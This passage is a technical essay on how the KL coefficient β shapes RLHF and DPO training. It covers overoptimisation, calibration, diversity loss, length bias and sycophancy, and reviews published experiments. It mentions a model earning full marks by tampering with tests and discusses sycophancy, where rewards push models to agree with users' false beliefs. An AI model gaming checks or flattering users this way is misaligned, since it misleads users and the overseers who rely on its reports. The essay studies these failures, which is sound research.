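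The drawback is that a single β no longer matches the policy to preferences of every strength. A 70% preference for coffee gives a margin of 0.2, which needs β = 0.24 to produce coffee 70% of the time. At that β, a unanimous preference for coffee produces it only 89% of the time.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy so that the reward margin becomes β times the shift in log-odds away from the reference model, and puts that into the Bradley-Terry loss. For each labelled pair, the loss is

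−log σ(β · (trained model's log-odds − reference model's log-odds))

where the log-odds are those of the preferred answer against the rejected one. If 70% of the labels on a pair favour coffee, the average loss is lowest when β times the shift equals 0.847. The shift is therefore 0.847/β, as in RLHF.

When the labels are unanimous, DPO's loss has no minimum at any finite shift, so training never converges. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed this with three possible answers and one label for each pair. After 18,000 updates, DPO gave nearly all the probability to the answer that won both its comparisons, at every β they tried. IPO stayed closer to the reference model when β was larger.

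Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran the corresponding experiment on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass over 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tried seven values of β with DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries of 256 posts with summaries from the dataset.

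Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with weak penalties did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest from the reference model and overoptimised almost at once, whereas the largest model under IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' law also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about as well.

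Unlike in the toy example, β clearly affected how far the models had moved by the end. The difference comes from the slope of the loss, which is eight times as steep at β = 0.1 as at β = 0.5 once the log-odds have shifted by 10. A larger β makes the loss flatten sooner, so the model moves less in a fixed number of updates, even if it would eventually end up in the same place. For unanimous labels in DPO, β therefore works only because training stops, which closely matches the early-stopping view.

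It is hard to know when to stop, though. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between DPO's win rates and either its loss or its accuracy on labelled pairs, so a developer couldn't tell when to stop from those numbers alone. Gao and colleagues could check against a gold model, but real projects need fresh human judgements or a trusted substitute.

A strong penalty didn't stop the model from favoring longer answers either. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length explained more of the change in its log-probability when the KL budget was small. They suspect that a model that can change only a little relies on the simplest features of the data.

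DPO's loss also leaves out answers that nobody labelled. Suppose one label favours coffee over tea, another favours tea over coffee, and none mentions water. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model split evenly between coffee and tea has the lowest possible loss, but so does a model that almost always says water, as long as it gives coffee and tea equal probabilities. No choice of β changes this, because the loss depends only on the ratio between those two probabilities. In RLHF, the model would at least receive a score when it answered water.

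Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF are equivalent as long as the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equivalence holds only if the reference model's log-odds for the preferred answer are above −margin/β, but the algebra behind DPO works on either side of that threshold. The threshold marks where the optimal policy starts to favour the answer that people prefer. If the reference model outputs coffee 1% of the time, the 0.847 margin makes coffee the more likely answer only when β is below 0.18.

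Yang and colleagues make a stronger case about training. A DPO run can keep lowering its loss while the model still favours the rejected answer, because any improvement on the reference model reduces the loss. Stopping early makes this outcome more likely. Their alternative adds constraints that push the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one.

### Better rewards and stronger penalties

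If β and training time both only control distance, a developer might do better to fix the reward. One way is to train several reward models and use their disagreement as a warning. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two versions. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score from any of the models, which is safe as long as at least one of them doesn't overrate the answer. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models from their average score.

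*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles of small reward models, with 44 million parameters each, under PPO with β = 0.01. With 25% of the training labels corrupted, performance stayed close to its best in runs extended to 10,000 steps, and the paper concludes that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. The ensembles kept their advantage with 35% of the labels corrupted.

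This is good evidence that long training on a learned reward need not end badly. It is weaker evidence that the KL penalty helps, because the long runs used the ensemble and the penalty together, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed. In principle, the two complement each other. An ensemble catches errors on which its members disagree, but if they all learned from the same labels, they may all overrate long answers. A penalty can still keep the model away from text that every member overrates if the reference model rarely produces it.

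Developers can also split the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels for each. Gao and colleagues' law predicts that this raises the gold score by b · d · log k, assuming that the constants stay the same and the distances add up. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gold score. The researchers expect the prediction to fail when the rounds become very short.

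The χ² penalty of Huang, Zhan and colleagues challenges the choice of distance itself. Define the χ² divergence as the average, over the reference model's answers, of (π(y)/ρ(y) − 1)². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

gain in average learned reward ≤ √(variance of the reward × χ² divergence)

where the variance is that of the reference model's scores. In the heavy-tailed example the variance is 0.75, so a gain of 15 requires a χ² divergence of at least 300. The three policies in the table have χ² divergences of about 10⁴, 10⁶ and 10⁸. Moving to rarer answers makes the KL divergence smaller and the χ² divergence larger, so a χ² penalty blocks the route to catastrophic Goodhart whenever the reward has a finite variance.

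Stopping a KL-penalised run early wouldn't reproduce the effect of a χ² penalty, because the two penalties favour different policies at every strength. Gao and colleagues varied only the KL penalty, so their finding that it acts like early stopping doesn't extend to χ².

### Where developers have dropped the penalty

Lambert lists recent models trained without a KL penalty, which gives the sceptics some support. But he links dropping the penalty to models that use tools, where a program can often check whether the model succeeded.

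Much of the case for β weakens when a program checks each answer and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward can't be heavy-tailed, and no reward model has to score unfamiliar text. A small penalty would also hardly change the optimum. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, so it would almost always complete even a task that the reference model completes once in a thousand attempts. The penalty also takes computing time, because it requires the reference model's probability for every token. Training can still be restrained without it, since a method like PPO limits each update.

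None of this necessarily applies to learned rewards. Lambert's examples don't show that developers have dropped the penalty when a reward model scores the answers, and the default of 0.05 in the open-instruct code suggests that some have kept it. A program that scores answers can also have loopholes. If it only checks whether some tests pass, a model can earn full marks by tampering with the tests. A KL penalty would discourage that only to the extent that the reference model rarely does it.

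## Whether trained models shift as the formula predicts

The argument that β distorts preferences and the argument that it corrects the reward's scale both describe the optimal policy, but a real training run may not reach it. The log-odds identity allows a direct test, which is to plot how far training moved the model's log-odds against the learned margin for many pairs of answers. At the optimum, the points lie on a line through the origin with slope 1/β. A run that stopped short of the optimum might still produce a line, but with a smaller slope.

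Xiao and colleagues had every quantity this plot needs, but their main score combines them in a way that makes the test much harder to interpret.

### The preference matching experiments

The researchers trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B with PPO on a public dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. They used a fifth of the data for supervised fine-tuning, two fifths for the reward model and two fifths for reinforcement learning. Each reward model had the same architecture as the language model it was used to train. They compared standard RLHF with their conditional method at β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

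Their main score is the preference matching divergence. For a pair of answers to a test prompt, let p be the trained model's implied preference probability for answer 1, and let q be the reward model's, calculated from reward/β. The pair's score is

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and the final score is the average over test prompts. Zero is a perfect match. A model that prefers an answer 90% of the time when the target is 70% scores 0.12, and one that prefers it 99.9% of the time when the target is 30% scores 1.2.

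| Model and method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard RLHF | 1.53 | 1.98 | 2.23 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional, α = 0.1 | 1.33 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional, α = 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional, α = 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.57 | 1.62 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard RLHF | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional, α = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional, α = 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
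| OPT-1.3B, conditional, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 0.89 |

The conditional method beats standard RLHF in every column. But scores in different columns aren't comparable, because q depends on β. The lower Llama scores at β = 0.1 are therefore not evidence of a closer match to people's preferences. On OPT, the same change in β barely changes the score of standard RLHF.

The paper's abstract claims an improvement of 29% to 41%, but these figures are each model's largest gain, taken at different values of β. The 41% is for OPT at β = 0.1, although the paper says its theory requires β = 1. At β = 1, the best conditional result on OPT is about 24% better than standard RLHF. The 29% is for Llama at β = 1, and its gain at β = 0.1 is only 13%. The tables give no error bars, and two OPT cells match to four decimal places (0.9732), which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

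Length could explain part of the gain. Answers from standard RLHF averaged 89 to 131 tokens, while those from the conditional method averaged 207 to 257. With α = 0.1 the average was 256 or 257 in all six runs, which looks like a length limit. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a model's preferences between answers are so extreme because the answers differ in length. If they scored each model on its own answers, and both answers in a pair reached the limit, the lengths would match and this cause of extreme preferences would disappear, whether or not the model had learned anything about preferences.

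The score is also a weak test of whether training reached the optimum. Suppose the reference model's log-odds for an answer are −7, a gap that a few extra tokens can produce, and the learned margin in its favour is 2. At β = 1, a model at the exact optimum scores 2.07 on this pair and an untrained model scores 2.12. At β = 0.1 the difference is clear, with the optimum scoring almost zero and the untrained model about 20. The reported averages at β = 0.1, 1.53 and 1.16, lie in between. The tables don't include the untrained reference model, which would have shown how much of each score was due to training.

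### How far the models moved

The same tables report a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.05 or less for standard RLHF. This is presumably an average per token, as the reported entropy must be, although the paper defines the divergence for whole answers. A whole-answer value that small would mean that the models hardly changed. OPT at β = 1 had a perplexity of 6.64, so the negative log-probability averages log 6.64, or about 1.89 nats, per token and totals nearly 170 nats for an 89-token answer. The reported entropy is 1.84, which is close to the per-token figure.

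Multiplying by average length gives a rough KL divergence per answer.

| β | Llama-2-7B (nats per answer) | OPT-1.3B (nats per answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | below 0.5 |

So "barely moved" is fair for OPT at β = 1 but not for Llama at β = 0.1, which moved about the distance that Ziegler and colleagues targeted in some of their runs.

The formula predicts a much bigger difference between the rows. If the reference model's rewards are normally distributed with variance s², the optimal policy's average reward is higher by s²/β, log Z grows by s²/(2β²), and the KL divergence is what remains:

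s²/β² − s²/(2β²) = s²/(2β²)

Cutting β from 1 to 0.1 should therefore multiply the KL divergence by 100. On Llama it grew about sixfold. The published figures have only two decimals, but rounding could hide an increase of at most a factor of 13. The formula would predict a sixfold increase if β fell by a factor of about 2.5. Real rewards aren't exactly normal, and a reward with a firm upper limit would also produce slower growth. Still, the β = 0.1 run most likely ended far short of its optimum.

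Llama's entropy per token fell from 1.05 to 0.92 at the lower β, as expected if the model were concentrating on fewer answers. But its answers also got longer, so the entropy per answer rose slightly, from about 113 nats to about 121. OPT's entropy barely changed, from 1.84 at β = 1 to 1.85 at β = 0.1. These figures do not fit a model whose 70% preferences have become near-certainties.

### Temperature after RLHF

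Better evidence that RLHF multiplies log-odds comes from work on calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that the probabilities of a policy trained for helpfulness and harmlessness looked very miscalibrated. Raising the sampling temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several different evaluations. The paper also reports that, in earlier tests of gender bias, RLHF policies scored much like a basic language model at a lower temperature.

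For a question with two one-token answers, a temperature T divides the model's log-odds by T. If the base model was calibrated and T = 2.5 restores calibration after RLHF, then RLHF had multiplied the log-odds by about 2.5. By the identity, the reward's contribution, margin/β, was then about 1.5 times the base model's log-odds. This is plausible where the reward model tends to give higher rewards to answers to which the base model already assigns high probability.

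The formula can be tested by varying β. If training reaches the optimum, halving β doubles the reward's contribution to 3 times the base log-odds, and restoring calibration then takes a temperature of 4. Doubling β lowers that temperature to 1.75. The 2022 experiment was quick, covered only one kind of policy, and didn't vary β. The paper also warns that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't undo.

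*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's log-probabilities, and *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) describes token-level calibration after RLHF as often significantly degraded. Neither finding identifies a low β as the cause, because a reward with inflated margins has the same effect on the optimum. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* looks for the cause in the reward model.

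A temperature also can't reverse a preference, since dividing log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models sampled at the maximum temperature still used confident phrases more often than doubtful ones. The paper also scored such phrases with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which gave confident phrases a higher average score (0.8) than doubtful ones (−1.9).

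Temperature also differs from β because it rescales the reference model's log-odds along with the reward. In the earlier example with a 20% reference model, halving β raised coffee from 37% to 58%. Halving the temperature would lower it from 37% to 25%, because coffee is still the less likely drink.

### Changing β after training

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows how to get the effect of a different β without retraining. Developers normally compare values of β by training a model at each one, which is expensive. But the reference model and one trained model together already contain the reward, because the log of the ratio of their probabilities is reward/β plus a constant. Multiplying that log-ratio by a factor λ produces the optimal policy for β/λ. In log-odds,

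new log-odds = (1 − λ) × reference log-odds + λ × trained log-odds

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the trained model, and 2 gives the optimal policy for half the original β. In the coffee example, the reference log-odds are −1.39 and the trained log-odds are −0.54, so λ = 2 gives log-odds of 0.31, or a probability of 58%.

This is exact for whole answers. But a language model writes one token at a time, and mixing the two models' token probabilities gives only an approximation, because the mixing rescales each token's probabilities without accounting for the tokens that could follow.

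The derivation assumes that the trained model is the optimal policy for its β. If it isn't, λ = 2 doubles whatever shift training produced. That may still be useful to a developer who wants a stronger or weaker version of a model, but it would be wrong to label the result β/λ. The formula could also be tested by training a model at β = 1, realigning it to 0.1 with λ = 10, and comparing the result with a model trained at 0.1. Judging by the Llama distances above, the two would probably differ a lot.

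### What happens when developers vary β in training

A lower β should always raise the average learned reward at the optimum, because that average rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the policy, which can't be negative. *SuperHF* (2023) reports the opposite for coefficients up to 0.2. The average score at the end of RLHF training rose from −2.86 with no penalty to −2.77 at a coefficient of 0.1 and a peak of −1.85 at 0.2, then fell to −2.13 at 0.4.

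The paper attributes the low scores to training instability at low coefficients. It kept every other setting fixed at the values from its best RLHF run, and those values may have suited a coefficient near 0.2. The low scores could also mean that the runs had overoptimised, if the reward model used for scoring was separate from the one used in training. The caption leaves this unclear, because it calls these training scores but attributes them to a reward labelled "test". Either way, the formula would have given wrong predictions for these models at coefficients below 0.2.

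Other sweeps go in the expected direction. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used coefficients of 0, 5, 50 and 500. They were this large because the reward, a negative mean squared error, had a large magnitude. Higher coefficients kept the model closer to its starting point and gave smaller gains on the measure it was trained to improve. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the coefficient for PPO and a new algorithm on two standard tasks, Reddit summaries and single-turn dialogue, with learned reward models. The researchers suspected that the two algorithms would trade reward against KL divergence differently. If both maximised the same penalised objective perfectly, they would make the same trade-off.

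The clearest recent sweep, in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026), uses no learned reward. The paper introduces a benchmark of problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or planning around the contents of a pantry. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. The paper measures diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions.

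One experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with KL penalties (β) of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It used a variant of GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Larger penalties preserved more diversity but lowered average accuracy somewhat across three kinds of problem. On pantry problems, diversity was 0.91 before training and 0.93 after training at β = 0.3, but zero after plain training without the penalty. On algebra problems, the model trained at β = 0.3 solved only 21% within eight attempts, against 82% for a rival method that keeps retraining the model on one stored example of each solution it has found.

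This result is closer to a failure than a success for the formula, even though a higher β protects variety. All correct solutions earn the same reward here, so, as in the earlier maths example, the optimal policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions at every positive β. Diversity among correct answers should therefore have stayed near its starting value at 0.001, as it did at 0.3. Instead it depended on β, which means that β was changing how training proceeded as well as which policy was optimal.

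d'Aliberti and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a model gives correct solution A 30% of the time, correct solution B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The average reward is 0.5, so each correct answer beats the average by 0.5. An ordinary policy gradient step changes an answer's score inside the model in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

which is 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B. A pulls ahead of B although they earn the same reward, and at the next step it has a bigger lead to build on. The idealised update behind the early-stopping argument doesn't have this problem, because it raises the log-probability of A and B equally. A KL penalty opposes the drift once it begins, and a larger β opposes it harder.

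Wang, Shen and colleagues found the same thing in a much smaller setting in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025). They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 points. Without a KL term, the variety of its paths kept shrinking even after the model reached 100% training accuracy. With a KL term, the model kept more variety but was sometimes less accurate.

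Neither experiment tests the case that matters most for preference matching, in which a learned reward assigns different values to two acceptable answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues do cite earlier work by Kirk and colleagues as evidence that RLHF can narrow a model's outputs. They also tested seven commercial and open frontier models without training them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of the harder graph-colouring problems, but in 95% of pairs of its correct answers, both answers gave the same colouring. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the model was trained with a KL coefficient or, if it was, how much that contributed to the repetition.

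### Nominal and effective β

A model trained with one value of β may behave like the optimal policy for a different value. This second value, the effective β, is the reciprocal of the slope in the plot of log-odds shifts against learned margins.

Stopping early is the simplest reason for a gap. Under the idealised update with step size η, each step shrinks the remaining distance to the optimum, in log-odds, by a factor of 1 + ηβ. After T steps,

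effective β = β / (1 − (1 + ηβ)^(−T))

The table uses η = 0.1 and the three coefficients from Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

| Nominal β | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a short run, a tenfold difference in nominal β has the effect of a roughly 1.5-fold one. Low coefficients take the longest to reach their optimum, so their nominal values are the most misleading. The Llama results would be consistent with this, since a tenfold change in β had roughly the effect of a 2.5-fold change there.

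Another reason is clipping. Training code often caps the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, because a few extreme samples would otherwise make the penalty very noisy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* describes a trade-off in which the cap reduces sampling noise but changes the objective, a mismatch that more data doesn't remove. The cap matters most for answers that the reference model almost never gives. In the earlier gibberish example, the full penalty at β = 0.2 kept gibberish to 2.2% of answers. If the code caps the log-ratio for a whole answer at 5, the penalty for gibberish is at most 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is less than its learned reward of 2, so the policy that maximises the clipped objective writes gibberish almost every time.

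The result can also depend on how the code estimates the KL divergence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that developers have been choosing estimators for the wrong property, how accurately they measure the divergence. An accurate estimator can still push the model in the wrong direction when training differentiates it.

They compare three formulas. As before, π and ρ are the trained and reference models' probabilities for an answer. Then k1 is log(π/ρ), k2 is half the square of k1, and k3 is ρ/π − 1 + log(π/ρ). Code can subtract one of these from the reward, as PPO does with k1, or add it to the training loss as a separate term, as GRPO does with k3. In each case, a sampled answer gets a push of (reward − β · c), where c depends on the formula and where it is used. A positive push makes the answer more likely.

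| Implementation | c | Answer 10 times as likely as under the reference | Answer a tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (PPO) | log(π/ρ) | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| k2 as a loss | log(π/ρ) | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| k3 as a loss (GRPO) | 1 − ρ/π | 0.9 | −9 |
| k1 as a loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two optimise the intended penalty, provided that the samples come from the current model. The last has no effect on average, whether β is 1 or 100. It pushes every answer down equally, and since the probabilities have to sum to 1, the pushes cancel. This happens even though k1 is an unbiased estimate of the divergence's value.

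GRPO's version matters most in practice because developers used it for influential models such as DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues call it a biased first-order approximation. It agrees with the intended penalty while the two models are close, but its c can never exceed 1, however much more likely an answer has become. Training settles when reward − β · c is the same for every answer, and with c = 1 − ρ/π that is the condition for the optimum under the forward KL penalty. As the earlier coffee example showed, the forward KL penalty keeps the minority drink more likely at a low β than the usual penalty does, but it is much worse at preventing gibberish. At β = 1, the GRPO version allows about 50% gibberish, compared with 0.0007% under the usual penalty.

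These figures come from treating a whole answer as a single choice, as Liu and colleagues do in their proofs, but real code applies the penalty to each token. They also depend on using fresh samples for each update, but many implementations reuse a batch of answers for several. Liu and colleagues say that code which puts the penalty in the loss usually omits the correction this reuse requires.

GRPO adds a further complication by dividing the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. With a reward of 1 or 0, a prompt that the model solves half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the division doubles the margin between right and wrong answers. For a prompt that it solves one time in ten, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the margin more than triples. The effective KL coefficient therefore varies between prompts and changes as the model improves, even though the nominal β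 is fixed.

Some developers also change the reference model during training. Liu and colleagues describe ProRL, which periodically resets the reference to the current policy, so that the penalty is measured from there. If each stage reached its optimum, k stages would multiply the original reference probabilities by exp(reward/β) k times, so five stages at β = 0.5 would end at the optimal policy for β = 0.1.

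## Which reward errors a low coefficient magnifies

Changing β can fully correct only a scale error. Against a reward that favours long answers or flattering ones, the calibration view has little to offer, while the protection view recommends a larger β. How much a larger β helps depends on the size of the error compared with the true margin. (The figures below assume that training reaches the optimum. For a run that stops short, β stands for the effective β.)

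### Errors larger than the true margin

When the reference model gives two responses equal probability, the trained model's log-odds between them are (true margin + error)/β, where β is the KL coefficient, the true margin is the difference in their true rewards, and the error is the reward model's error in that difference. Lowering β can't change the sign of the log-odds, so it makes the trained model favor the same response more strongly. This is the better response unless the error points against the true margin and is larger than it.

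Suppose people split 55 to 45 between two answers, a true margin of 0.20. The table gives the probability of the majority's answer when the reward model errs against it by different amounts.

| Error | Learned margin | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.88 | over 0.999 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.475 | 0.27 | 0.007 |

The last two reward models produce language models that a developer could hardly tell apart at β = 1, but at β = 0.02 one language model almost always gives the majority's answer and the other almost never does.

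Reward errors reverse close preferences most easily. An error of 0.30 can overturn any majority below 57%, and an error of 1 can overturn any majority below 73%.

A reference model that favors the majority's answer can delay the reversal. If it gives that answer 80% of the time, its log-odds of 1.39 outweigh the learned margin of −0.10 divided by β until β falls below about 0.07. The trained model still gives the majority's answer 60% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 35% at β = 0.05.

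### From single pairs to habits

Random errors favour the wrong answer on some prompts and overrate the right one on others, so they don't necessarily bias the model in a consistent direction. A systematic error pushes the model the same way on every prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how the effect of such an error depends on the KL penalty in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

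Let g be any feature of an answer, such as its length in tokens, or a variable that is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Differentiating the average of g under the optimal policy with respect to 1/β gives

rate of change of average g = covariance of g and the learned reward

where the covariance is over the optimal policy's own answers at that β. (Shapira and colleagues follow the physics convention, so their β is 1/β here.) The covariance is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to score higher.

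When the penalty is very strong, the optimal policy stays close to the reference model, and the average of a feature such as answer length shifts by roughly its covariance with the reward under the reference model, divided by β. A developer can estimate that covariance before training by sampling answers from the reference model and scoring them with the reward model. The estimate can't show whether the shift is an error, because longer answers may score higher for good reasons.

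### Familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that labellers favour text that sounds familiar, whatever its quality. They draw on psychological research which found that people like what they have met before and judge easily read text to be truer. They take the log-probability that a base model assigns to an answer as the measure of familiarity, and write

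learned reward = true quality + α · log ρ(y) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels from every margin. In the formula for the optimal policy, exp(α · log ρ(y)/β) is the same as ρ(y) raised to the power α/β. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to

ρ(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality/β)

If the reward model adds α times the reference model's log-probability to an answer's reward, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's log-odds by 1 + α/β, which grows as β falls. Suppose two answers are equally good, α is 0.5 and the reference model splits 60 to 40 between them. Without this bias, the split would stay at 60 to 40 for every β. The bias raises the favoured answer's probability to 0.65 at β = 1, where the factor is 1.5, and to 0.92 at β = 0.1, where it is 6.

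The KL penalty is poorly suited to this error because it mainly discourages answers that the reference model rarely gives. A model that always gave the favoured answer would have a KL divergence of only 0.51 nats, compared with 13.8 nats for one that always wrote the one-in-a-million gibberish of the earlier example.

A low β can still favour the less familiar answer if that answer is sufficiently better. If it is better by 0.405, enough for a 60% preference on quality alone, its share rises from 45% at β = 1 to 84% at β = 0.1, because its advantage in quality is about twice the familiarity bonus of 0.20. Lowering β does harm when answers are tied or nearly tied on quality, which is common with jokes and stories.

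Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating and tested whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. This is good evidence that probable text gets better ratings, but weaker evidence of a bias, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful.

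These estimates also need to be rescaled before they go into the exponent, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the fit used the average per token. For an answer of 200 tokens, 0.57 per unit of the average is about 0.003 per unit of the total. The exponent is then 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 1.14 at β = 0.02. Without the correction, the formula would give 6.7 and 29.5.

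Even so, the bonus can change the odds between two answers considerably. If the reference model makes one of two 200-token answers more probable by 0.1 nats per token, the bonus multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by 1.8 at β = 0.1 and by 17 at β = 0.02. But that answer was already 20 nats more probable before training, so the bonus adds little to an already extreme preference.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how the diversity of poems changed during the training of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model with a published checkpoint for each stage. Their diversity score is one minus the average similarity between the poems' embeddings. The base model scored 45.4%. When they simply asked for a poem, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training began, so a bias in the preference labels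 can't explain that part. The experiment compares stages of training, not values of β, so it doesn't test the exponent either.

Verbalized Sampling leaves β unchanged. It is a prompt that asks for several answers together with their probabilities, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. Five direct requests for a joke about cars produced the same flat-tyre joke each time, while Verbalized Sampling produced five different jokes. On poems, it kept the diversity score at around 30% after DPO.

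This fits the theory, in which each prompt has its own optimal policy. A model that always tells the same joke when asked for one can still give a varied list when asked for several, even if it gives the same list every time. The lost variety may therefore be easier to recover than the exponent suggests, at least for users who know to ask for a list.

### Length

The most direct evidence on how β affects a systematic reward error concerns length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models based on Llama-7B with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has long answers to general questions with human labels, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues with synthetic preferences. They used a standard coefficient of 0.04 and repeated the runs at 0.12. Larger values kept training from converging.

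| Dataset | Average tokens before PPO | After PPO, β = 0.04 | After PPO, β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 |

If length and reward are jointly normal over the reference model's answers, the covariance formula gives a length shift of exactly covariance/β at every β, so tripling β should cut the added length to a third. On WebGPT, the added length fell much further, from 130 tokens to 20. On Stack it barely fell, perhaps because the answers were already close to the length limit, and on RLCD it rose slightly. The formula is therefore at best a rough guide to these runs.

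Singhal and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain in learned reward came from something other than length. They grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and measured the improvement within each bin. With the standard coefficient, improvement within bins made up 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. With the higher coefficient, it made up 15%, 57% and 19%.

On WebGPT, the non-length share of the gain rose mainly because the total gain shrank from 0.82 to 0.20. The gain unrelated to length barely moved, from 0.02 to 0.03. The stronger penalty removed most of the reliance on length but did not lead the model to improve in other ways. Singhal and colleagues conclude that length remains dominant whichever part of PPO they change. The log-odds identity implies roughly the same, since it divides every part of the reward by the same β.

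However, language models standing in for human judges preferred the higher-coefficient run's answers to those of the standard run only 45% of the time on WebGPT and Stack, and 43% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may themselves favour longer answers, so some of the gap may reflect length rather than quality.

Another experiment replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer was to a target length. Such a reward is almost pure systematic error. The table shows how often the judges preferred each trained model to the model before PPO.

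| Dataset | Learned reward | Length reward with a KL penalty | Length reward without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 53% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 58% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 51% |

The length reward did about as well as the learned one, which suggests that the learned reward added little beyond a preference for length. The penalty helped a lot on RLCD and slightly elsewhere. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive padding is far from what the original model would write, so the penalty forces the trained model to reach the target length with real content. This partly supports the protection view. The penalty discouraged the worst ways of being long, but it didn't correct the reward for favoring length.

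### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models encourage it. They took factual questions and added a wrong belief to each, such as a user's tentative suggestion of an incorrect answer or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models.

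On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the average score was higher for agreeing with the user than for correcting them, so lowering β can make the model more sycophantic on those prompts. On the rest, the covariance formula predicts that lowering β slightly makes the model less sycophantic.

The test of this prediction used best-of-N sampling, where drawing more answers (a larger N) puts more weight on the reward, as lowering β does. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from, but that comparison involves a single checkpoint, so we can't tell from it how sycophancy varies with β.

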